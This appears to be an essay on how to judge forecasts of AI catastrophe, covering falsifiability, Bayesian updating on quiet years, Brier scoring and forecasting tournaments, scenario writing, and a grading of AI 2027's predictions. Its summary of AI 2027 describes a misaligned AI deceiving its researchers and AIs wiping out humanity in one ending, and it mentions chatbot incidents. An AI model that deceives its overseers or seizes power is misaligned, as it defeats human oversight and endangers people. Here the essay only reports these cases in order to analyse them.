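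When a prediction fails, the blame falls mostly on whichever assumption was less certain beforehand. But in practice, people decide how certain they were after they have seen the result. A theorist who said before the test that today's AIs are probably too weak to show their drives can fairly say so again afterwards. But that theorist has also admitted that the test is weak, and so cannot count the opposite result as strong support.

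### The dog in the burning room

In the LessWrong discussion about public wagers by OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, raised an objection aimed more directly at the AI debate. He compared the situation to a dog in a burning room. Someone who warns that the fire will kill the dog also expects the flames to grow and the room to get hotter and brighter. These predictions are risky if someone who disagrees thinks the fire will go out. But if the other person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, they both expect to see the same things until the very end.

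Kokotajlo concluded that a claim is falsifiable only relative to a rival claim, and that the relation is symmetric. If the pessimist has made no prediction that the optimist would dispute, the optimist has made none that the pessimist would dispute, so each could just as fairly call the other's view unfalsifiable. He thought they should instead compare their arguments and the assumptions behind them, as scientists do when two theories both fit the data.

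He also thought the critics had changed their position. In his telling, MIRI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was coming and would kill everyone. Most people replied that it wasn't coming and wouldn't kill everyone if it did. As the evidence accumulated, they accepted that it was coming, then dismissed the rest of MIRI's claim as unfalsifiable.

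If this history is right, MIRI deserves credit for the part of its forecast that others denied, but that credit doesn't automatically extend to the part about everyone dying. Another participant compared MIRI to physicists who correctly expected the Higgs boson to exist but seem to have been wrong in expecting a further theory, supersymmetry, to explain its mass. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted human-level AI, but expected it to turn out well. The approach of AGI is therefore strong evidence against the view that it was impossible, but almost no evidence about whether Kurzweil or MIRI is right about how it will turn out.

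The fire example also persuades partly because readers already know what fire does to animals. We are sure the dog will die, so we hardly need a prediction that separates the two views. Kokotajlo's opponent thought AI doom was more like a prophecy of supernatural disaster, and we would want to see a miracle or two before believing one of those. Kokotajlo agreed that the choice between these analogies was the crux. Anyone who finds the fire analogy apt has already accepted most of the case for doom.

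The symmetry is also less common than it looks. Suppose the optimist in the burning room expects the sprinklers to come on. The pessimist can inspect the sprinklers, so the two now disagree about something they can check before the dog is in danger. People who expect AI to go well usually have a reason too, such as confidence in a training method, and so do people who expect it to go badly. When two views agree about everything until the end, their holders usually haven't said why they expect the end they do. Where the two sides do expect the same observations, Kokotajlo is right that neither can reproach the other. But then neither can claim the observations as support, so a forecast of 80% and one of 20% both need some other basis.

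### Some day and never

Martin Randall, another LessWrong user, disputed the symmetry in the comments on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. If Jesus comes tomorrow, the second theory is false. If he doesn't, neither theory has been shown false, and the same is true of every later day. So only the second theory is falsifiable by the ordinary definition. Randall proposed calling two theories with identical predictions "indistinguishable" rather than unfalsifiable.

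Randall found real examples in a 2007 MIRI blog post. He read it as predicting, among other things, that an AI can get money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He thought these predictions had aged very well but had never been falsifiable. Even if the chatbots of 2025 had lacked charisma, a later one might have had it.

Randall is right about the definition. Popper had said the same about white ravens, and Norton reports that the logician Carl Hempel turned the point into an objection. The statement "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable, but its denial, "Some electron does not have spin one half", is not. Hempel found it odd that a person could stop doing science merely by wondering whether a scientific statement was false.

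Kokotajlo answered that the theory of a second coming must assign some probability to its happening tomorrow, while the rival theory assigns practically none. Each day without one is therefore slight evidence against the theory, and enough such days would come close to refuting it. He added that hardly any theory meets the strict definition of falsifiability. The main theories of cosmology allow a tiny probability that a random fluctuation of matter produces an observer with any given experiences, so no experience could contradict them. Randall replied that cosmologists assume they are not such observers, and that their theories are falsifiable once this assumption is included. Both men were in effect making Duhem's point that a theory can be tested only together with other assumptions.

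How much an uneventful year counts against a forecast of catastrophe depends on the yearly chance the forecast gives. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views: that a catastrophe will never come, and that it has a 10% chance of coming each year. A quiet year is certain on the first view and has a 90% probability on the second, so each quiet year multiplies the odds of the second view by 0.9. After five quiet years the odds are 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 to 1, which is a probability of 0.59/1.59, or about 37%. The table also shows the result for a yearly chance of 2%.

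| Quiet years | Probability of the "10% a year" view | Probability of the "2% a year" view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 45% |
| 20 | 11% | 40% |

Kokotajlo and Randall are each partly right. Before the first year, someone split evenly between "never" and "10% a year" should see a 5% chance of catastrophe that year. If it happens, the "10% a year" view becomes certain. If it doesn't, the probability of that view falls from 50% to 47.4%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average exactly 50%, so the test is fair to both views, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. But a catastrophe would refute "never" at once, while each year without one only slightly lowers the probability of "10% a year", and this is the difference Randall had in mind.

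Someone who predicts a catastrophe "some day" without giving a rate can always switch to a lower one. Twenty years without a catastrophe would make a yearly chance of 10% look unlikely, but would be only weak evidence against 2%. Quiet years can never refute the claim that a catastrophe will come eventually, but they can push its supporters towards versions that give less reason for alarm in the near future. A yearly chance of 10% implies an 88% chance of catastrophe within twenty years, while a yearly chance of 0.1% implies only 2%. These figures assume that the danger stays the same from year to year, which few people believe about AI.

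### The complaint about crying wolf

If the danger grows, earlier years without harm may be weak evidence that the next one will be safe. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then about 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

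Alexander thinks critics of AI safety have been reasoning like the patient. As he describes it, they complain that safety advocates panicked about AIs trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, then 10^24, and are now panicking about 10^25, although all the earlier ones proved safe. He replies that AI will presumably become dangerous at some level, meaning it could hack important systems or help terrorists. Since nobody knows the level, it makes sense to check each time, and the first few checks will probably find nothing.

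He also works out how much a failed alarm should count, using the example of fears that Western arms deliveries to Ukraine would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. Suppose one theory implies that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a strike, and another implies no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely and then sees three deliveries without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being right.

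The doctor's case differs from this one because the chance of death rises with the dose. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the drug becomes lethal at or below 1,000 mg, and thinks the limit is equally likely to lie in each of the ten 100 mg steps. The first step then has a 9% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives 500 mg, the doctor's confidence that there is a lethal dose in this range should drop from 90% to 82%. Yet the chance that the next step kills has risen from 9% to 16%, because the remaining danger lies in fewer steps. The patient now has good evidence that the doctor was too worried about the drug in general, but also more reason than before to refuse the next 100 mg.

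*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one. The patient's survival after taking 100 mg is not a severe test of the claim that 1,000 mg can kill. Likewise, the harmlessness of a weak AI is not a severe test of the claim that a much stronger one would be dangerous.

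Alexander sees that this reasoning could excuse any alarmist, so he imagines Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. They win and don't become dictators, and she says it again. He thinks people should lose trust in her, because nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election until it is certain. How quickly they should lose it depends on the probability she gave. Suppose Penny put the chance at 90%, and a listener who thought it was practically zero gave both opinions equal weight, for a combined estimate of 45%. After three Republican wins without a dictatorship, the estimate should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, the same three wins would barely count against her.

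Whether warnings about AI resemble the doctor's or Penny's depends on the danger they describe. It is hard to believe that AI could keep improving for centuries without becoming able to do serious harm, so the doctor is the better comparison for that claim. The claim that an AI will one day kill everyone is more like Penny's warning of dictatorship, since it may never happen and Alexander's argument gives no reason to think it must. The argument does show that being wrong about small models does little to discredit someone who believes the danger grows with capability.

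The complaint about crying wolf is also valid only if safety advocates have made predictions that failed. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that Alexander was explaining away failed predictions. When another asked which prediction of AI danger had failed, the first admitted to having no idea where to find one. If tests of a model find nothing, an advocate who gave 90% to a disaster has made a failed prediction, but one who said only that the model might be dangerous and should be tested has not. Critics can't tell the two apart unless the advocates stated their probabilities, so safety advocates who want protection from this complaint have a good reason to publish numbers.

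### What remains of Popper's idea

In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that people who reason in probabilities still have a use for Popper's idea of falsification. He writes that "Naive Popperianism is bad, but so is naive anti-Popperianism," and thinks statisticians should use probabilities to work out what a model implies and then try to show that the model is wrong. He was responding to a news article, which reported that several philosophers at a workshop thought science had replaced falsification with a sliding scale of trust between 0% and 100%.

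Gelman and his colleagues used this method to study American elections. They began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state, but its results did not fit the survey data. They then let the effect vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi stress that nobody calculated the probability that either model was true, and that the first model failed before anyone had specified the second. Similarly, physicists knew around 1900 that something was wrong with Newton's physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

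The sums above call for caution because they divide all belief between "never" and a fixed yearly chance, and the truth is probably neither. Gelman doubts that it makes sense to speak of the probability that a whole hypothesis is true, although he grants that such figures can be useful. On his approach, someone with the "10% a year" view should work out what else it implies, such as how many minor accidents should come before a major one, and compare that with the record. If the two don't match, the person should build a better model, perhaps one in which the danger depends on what AIs can do and how carefully people use them. The simple sum is still useful to a government that must choose between two advisers with different numbers, because it shows how far a given stretch of quiet years should move someone who takes both advisers seriously, though not whether both are wrong.

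Popper's objection to vague theories still applies when forecasts are probabilities, because a theory that spreads its probability thinly over many outcomes gains little from any of them, although it also limits its losses. Suppose two forecasters are sure that AI will pass some test within the next twenty years. One gives each year 5%. The other gives 25% to each of two particular years and divides the remaining 50% equally among the other eighteen. If AI passes the test in one of the two favoured years, the odds shift fivefold in favour of the bolder forecaster. If it passes in any other year, they shift in favour of the vaguer one, but only by a factor of 1.8.

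Randall and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on this. Randall had given the example of an unfalsifiable theory on which the sky could be green or not green. Kokotajlo replied that, once people looked up, this theory would still lose credibility relative to a rival that had predicted a blue sky. Randall described falsifiability as the shadow of a deeper principle, on which it counts in a theory's favour that the evidence could have gone against it. If so, falsifiability is a rough version of a test that probabilities can express more exactly.

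The philosopher Imre Lakatos rejected more of Popper's view than Gelman does. A reader quoted him under Gelman's post as saying that refutations are not the mark of failure, since there are observations that every theory can't explain. Lakatos judged theories by their "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions", and a few of these can be enough. One of his examples was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758. The comet returned that year, after Halley had died.

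Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by adjusting other assumptions, as Duhem had said they could. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments keep leading to new predictions that come true, as when astronomers saved Newton's theory by proposing Neptune and then found it. A programme degenerates when its supporters only ever adjust it to fit what has already happened. By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares could have revised their theory after language models appeared, as long as the revised theory then predicted something surprising that came true. The same applies to optimists who have changed their reasons for expecting AI to go well. Lakatos set no time limit, because a degenerating programme can recover, so his standard is harder to apply to a dispute about the next ten years than to Newton.

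## How a track record is scored

Popper and Lakatos both judged theories, but someone who wants to know whom to believe about AI can instead judge the forecasters, by checking everything they have predicted against what happened. No single claim then has to pass or fail. If one event that a forecaster put at 70% doesn't happen, that proves little, but if only forty of a hundred such events happen, the forecaster's probabilities are clearly too high. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe this as a choice between testing theories and testing theorists. They point out that someone who states a theory in ordinary words has plenty of room to decide what counts as a fair test; a probability written down in advance leaves much less.

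### Weather forecasters and political experts

Meteorologists were the first to work out how to score a track record. By 1950 they had argued for half a century about how to grade weather forecasts. One difficulty was that forecasters could improve their grades by "playing the system", forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for probability forecasts that would give them no reason to do so. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

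Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, tried the score on ten forecasts of rain, which scored 0.095. (He used a scale from 0 to 2, on which this was 0.19. Some researchers still do, so their scores are twice as high as those on the 0-to-1 scale.) It had rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which is worse, so the forecasts did distinguish wet weather from dry. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, though, it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

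The psychologist Philip Tetlock used similar methods on experts in politics and economics. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 of them, on subjects such as elections, inflation and wars. (WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the total as more than 82,000, apparently because each prediction consisted of several probabilities.) According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. The experts rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10.

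The experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome one chance in three. They did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, as Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. They were also overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

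The experts' style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ones "foxes". The hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing would have. The foxes did better than guessing, and sometimes better than the simple rules, though not by a wide margin. When a result surprised the foxes, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their earlier probabilities required, while hedgehogs did so by 19%. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which is a good reason to write forecasts down.

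Tetlock had promised the experts in this study anonymity, which gave them little reason to try hard, and they got no training and little feedback. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament to find out how accurate forecasters could become. Five research groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training in probability roughly halved their overconfidence for the following year.

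### From question to score

One of the tournament's questions was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. To write such a question, the organisers must choose an event and a deadline, then set resolution criteria that specify in advance what counts as recognition and who decides. Each forecaster recorded a probability and could change it whenever news arrived. After the deadline, the organisers resolved the question as "no" and scored the forecast that had stood on each day. Someone who had said 20% throughout would have scored 0.2², or 0.04.

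A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Anyone can get 0.25 without any knowledge by saying 50% every time, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better that way. A low average isn't impressive either if the questions were easy. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a common remedy, which is to measure how far each person's score on a question lies from the average score of everyone who answered it.

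Some of IARPA's questions were conditional. For one, forecasters gave the probability that North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and the probability that it would if the committee didn't. The organisers could score only the forecast whose condition was met. Similarly, forecasts about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence can be scored only if someone builds one.

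Most disputes come from the wording of the question. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. Even a forecast with dates can be too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

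The forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* gives four conditions for a valid record:

- The forecaster registered the forecasts in advance.
- They are so clear that people agree on whether the event happened.
- They include probabilities or other numbers, so that others can check the forecaster's calibration.
- There are enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

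The post describes a financial pundit who fails all four. The pundit keeps saying that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market falls. The post mainly criticizes Yudkowsky, who had mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for slowly reaching conclusions about AI that he had reached years earlier, though he hadn't published forecasts that anyone could compare with theirs. Yudkowsky had explained that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". The author answers that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky can't know how good his intuitions are unless he tests them. The author credits him for making public bets. One reader agreed with the argument but thought it unfair to single out Yudkowsky, since few people in his community have a significant record either.

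The author also warns against assuming that everyone will know when AGI has arrived. A Metaculus question on the subject was too ambiguous to resolve, and Barnett had to suggest clarifications. Informal predictions of AGI are usually much vaguer.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Brier wanted forecasters to do best by giving their real opinions, and a little algebra from Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that his score achieves this. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster believes and *q* the one that the forecaster announces. If the event happens, which has probability *p*, the score is (1 − *q*)². If it doesn't, the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

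*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so forecasters who report anything other than their true belief expect a worse score. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 50% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

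Other scores that look just as sensible don't have this property. If the organisers scored the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it, the same person would expect a score of 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70% and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Forecasters would soon learn to claim certainty about everything they thought more likely than not.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at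 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had said 0% would score minus infinity and could never make up for it. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

If only first place counts, honesty may not be the best strategy under either rule. In a big tournament with one prize, contestants of ordinary ability are more likely to win if they exaggerate their forecasts, because a few of those who exaggerate will get lucky and finish ahead of everyone who was honest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) presents contests designed so that being truthful is still the best strategy.

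### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use. Moore and colleagues give the example of someone who says 50% every day in a city where it rains on half of all days. If a second forecaster says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. The second can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which psychologists call discrimination.

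A third forecaster might pick out the same wet and dry days as the second but say only 60% and 40%, which would score 0.18. Anyone with access to the record could correct these forecasts by reading each "60%" as 90% and each "40%" as 10%. No such correction would work for the forecaster who always says 50%. The Good Judgment Project made a similar correction when it combined its volunteers' probabilities and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, which Tetlock and colleagues credit with a 35% improvement over a simple average. Discrimination is harder to add after the forecasts are made, but people can improve at it. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together improved both calibration and discrimination.

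### How many forecasts it takes

Two forecasters, A and B, each make predictions about the same ten events. A always says 90% and B always says 60%. If eight of the events happen, A's score is (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.170. The table gives the other scores.

| Events that happen | A (always 90%) | B (always 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.250 | 0.220 |

A single event reverses the ranking. The likelihood ratio favours A by 1.6 to 1 if eight events happen, but favours B by 3.7 to 1 if only seven do. Neither ratio should do much to change the mind of anyone who already had good reason to trust one of the forecasters. Even if each event really had an 80% chance of happening, which would put A's forecasts closer to the truth, there was a 32% chance that seven or fewer would happen and B would get the better score. Over a hundred such events, B's chance of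 getting the better score would fall to about 9%.

Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend using at least a hundred questions to identify the best forecasters, but even then luck still has a large effect on the results. In Aldous's simulations of 100-question tournaments, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three-quarters of the time.

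The winner of a large tournament may not be one of its best forecasters. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, and found that the most accurate ones never won. The winner was most likely to be around the hundredth best. The top contestants gave nearly the same forecasts, so their scores were nearly the same. The weaker ones' forecasts varied more, and a few of them happened to err toward what actually happened. The effect is this strong only if the best contestants are almost perfect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which he thinks is unrealistic for people who read the same news.

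Giving the winners new questions tests whether they were just lucky. Each year the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its volunteers into teams together and called them superforecasters. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they didn't. The teams and the name may have helped, and Tetlock and colleagues hadn't yet tested the same people without them. But skill also seems to persist among forecasters in general. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants over 199 events and found that the differences between them were surprisingly consistent over time.

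A hundred questions also tell us less than they seem to if the answers depend on one another. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, explain this with elections. A forecaster who calls the result in all fifty US states appears to make fifty predictions every four years, but an error in the polls usually affects many states at once. They calculate how uncertain an estimate of the forecaster's accuracy remains after *T* elections in *N* states:

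variance = *σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / (*N* × *T*) + *σ*²*ρ* / *T*

In this formula, *σ*² is the variance of a single call and *ρ* is the correlation between calls in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states provide less evidence than five independent ones.

US presidential elections produce only one national result every four years. Grimmer and colleagues find that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who tosses a coin. Distinguishing a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% would take 2,588 years. AI forecasters can be scored on more questions, but the answers to many of them are correlated. Someone who predicts twenty benchmark scores for the same December may in effect have made only one prediction, about how fast AI will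 improve that year.

### What a record leaves out

Tournament organisers choose questions they will be able to resolve. IARPA wanted questions with clear criteria and answers that would usually arrive within a year, and the average question stayed open for 114 days. The results are good evidence about forecasts of that kind, but not about how the same people would do on questions nobody thought to ask, which may matter most. Gardner and Tetlock looked back at *The Economist*'s forecast for 2011 and found no mention of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake or the killing of Osama bin Laden. People who write questions about AI have a similar reason to prefer benchmark scores to events that are harder to define, such as humans losing control of it.

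A track record can also leave out failed forecasts. Forecasters may stay silent on hard questions, and people who grade old public statements can choose which ones to grade. Tournament organisers can prevent the first problem by giving a score to everyone who skips a question. The Good Judgment Project used the median score of the person's group. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI forecasters, counts each missing forecast as 50% on some questions and as the crowd's estimate on others. It also uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. When researchers test an AI on past events instead, information about the outcome can leak into the test, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

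Until a prediction market's question resolves, Karger and colleagues score forecasts by their distance from the crowd's latest estimate. This works well if the crowd is moving towards the truth. But if one forecaster sees a danger that everyone else has missed, that person will have the worst score in the group until the question resolves.

Scores are least informative about very small probabilities, which limits their use in arguments about catastrophe. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a thousand independent risks whose true chance is 1%, this tenfold error adds, on average, only about 0.08 to the total Brier score for all thousand questions. Saying 80% about a single coin toss would add 0.09. The logarithmic score is far more sensitive to such errors, but exposing them would still take at least a few hundred comparable events, and there are not hundreds of independent risks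 of AI catastrophe on which to test a forecaster. IARPA's tournament is little help because the organisers tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Some forecasters were completely certain anyway, and the outcomes they were certain of happened 84% of the time, less often than outcomes that forecasters put at 95%, which happened 90% of the time.

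## Reasoning through scenarios

A track record requires many resolved forecasts, and a catastrophe that would happen only once can't provide them. Military and business planners have often had the same problem, and many of them write scenarios instead.

Herman Kahn made the method famous in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know how a nuclear war between the superpowers might start and what would follow, but there had never been one to study. So he wrote out imaginary crises, asking at each step what the governments would do next, and called the results scenarios, a term from the film industry. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described them as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where someone has to decide.

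In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell brought the method into business. They gave Shell's managers several accounts of how the oil market might develop, including some in which the producing countries held back supply and the price shot up. When the price did shoot up in late 1973, the managers had at least thought about it beforehand. Wack had been less interested in predicting a date than in making them notice that their plans assumed cheap oil. This one famous success isn't a track record, since hardly anyone remembers the scenarios that came to nothing, but people still cite it as proof that scenarios work.

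### How to write one

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario about AI. It starts in mid-2025 and follows AI, period by period, to superintelligence.

A scenario about AI needs a starting state that specifies what AIs can do, which companies lead and how much computing power they have. *AI 2027* opens with AI agents that can order a meal or add up numbers in a spreadsheet but aren't widely used.

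The writers then extend measured trends, such as the growth of computing power or of AI time horizons. This takes judgement, because several curves can fit the same data but diverge later. Many people expect fast growth to level off soon, and they have often been wrong about when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes forecasters who predicted every year that the growth of solar power was about to flatten, but it continued. In early 2026 a Wharton team fitted curves to AI time horizons and picked out a likely path. The essay ranks this prediction as an even worse miss than the solar forecasts, because the next model's time horizon was so far from that path.

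Trends don't determine what people will decide, so the writers also ask what each actor would do next, given what it wants and knows. For this, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on wargames in which people play companies, governments and AIs. When an actor could easily make either of two choices, the writers branch the story. Finally, they list early signs that observers should see fairly soon if events are following the story.

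Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over.

In the finished version, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. By early 2027, its AIs can do the work of its best programmers, China has stolen one of these AIs, and each generation is helping to build the next. That autumn, researchers find evidence that the newest AI is misaligned and has been deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI because it fears that China will catch up, and a few years later the AIs wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the AI and has the company build others that people can understand better, and humans stay in charge, although only a small group holds power.

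Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as their best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures". They chose a single detailed path because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, so in November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at the time of publication, but their median dates were somewhat later. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it more likely than not that AGI will arrive after 2028.

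### Measuring reality against the story

A scenario that attaches numbers to dates can be graded as those dates pass. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantity a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If the scenario had a quantity reaching a certain level in 12 months and it actually took 18, its multiplier is 12/18, or 0.67. They concluded that the quantities they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

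Some of the individual results were far from that average:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

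The coding score was 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Customer spending on AI nevertheless grew slightly faster than predicted.

The overall figure of 65% is clearly rough, because it depends on how the predictions are averaged. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the graders thought less central than what AIs can do. They therefore averaged within each category first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, the graders chose the method that made their scenario look worse.

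In the scenario, AIs take over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, after 33 months. If events move at 65% of that pace, dividing by 0.65 stretches these intervals to 32 and 51 months, so AIs would take over coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and after allowing for this they moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

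For time horizons, the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo got a multiplier of 1.04 when they compared METR's measurements with a typical run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that matched the story's dates. They got 0.66 when they used the curve on the graph they had shown readers, but a programming error had distorted that curve. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), each doubling of the time horizon should have been 15% easier than the one before, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. As a result, the curve rose too steeply in 2025, although it reached a similar height by the start of 2027.

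Progress was therefore either slightly ahead of the prediction or a third behind it. The 1.04 is the better test of what the forecasters believed, and the 0.66 is the better test of what most readers saw. A track record ought to use the published curve, or else forecasters could disown any graph that missed. (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger shortfall in companies' own data on real research tasks.)

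Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace too. This is weaker evidence, because they were grading their own work and some of the descriptions were easy to get right. They admit that the passage on how companies train AIs was already true when they wrote it. The story also said there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode looks like a counterexample, but a footnote excluded behaviour that users provoke, and Lifland and Kokotajlo left open how far the episode counts.

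By July 2026, new data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. Some of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the failed one about SWE-bench. The AI Futures Project also listed what the story had got wrong about 2026. China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, as far as anyone could tell. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI hadn't moved, which was the largest numerical error. And Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents, whereas the story's OpenBrain could by then keep out criminal gangs and its own disgruntled employees.

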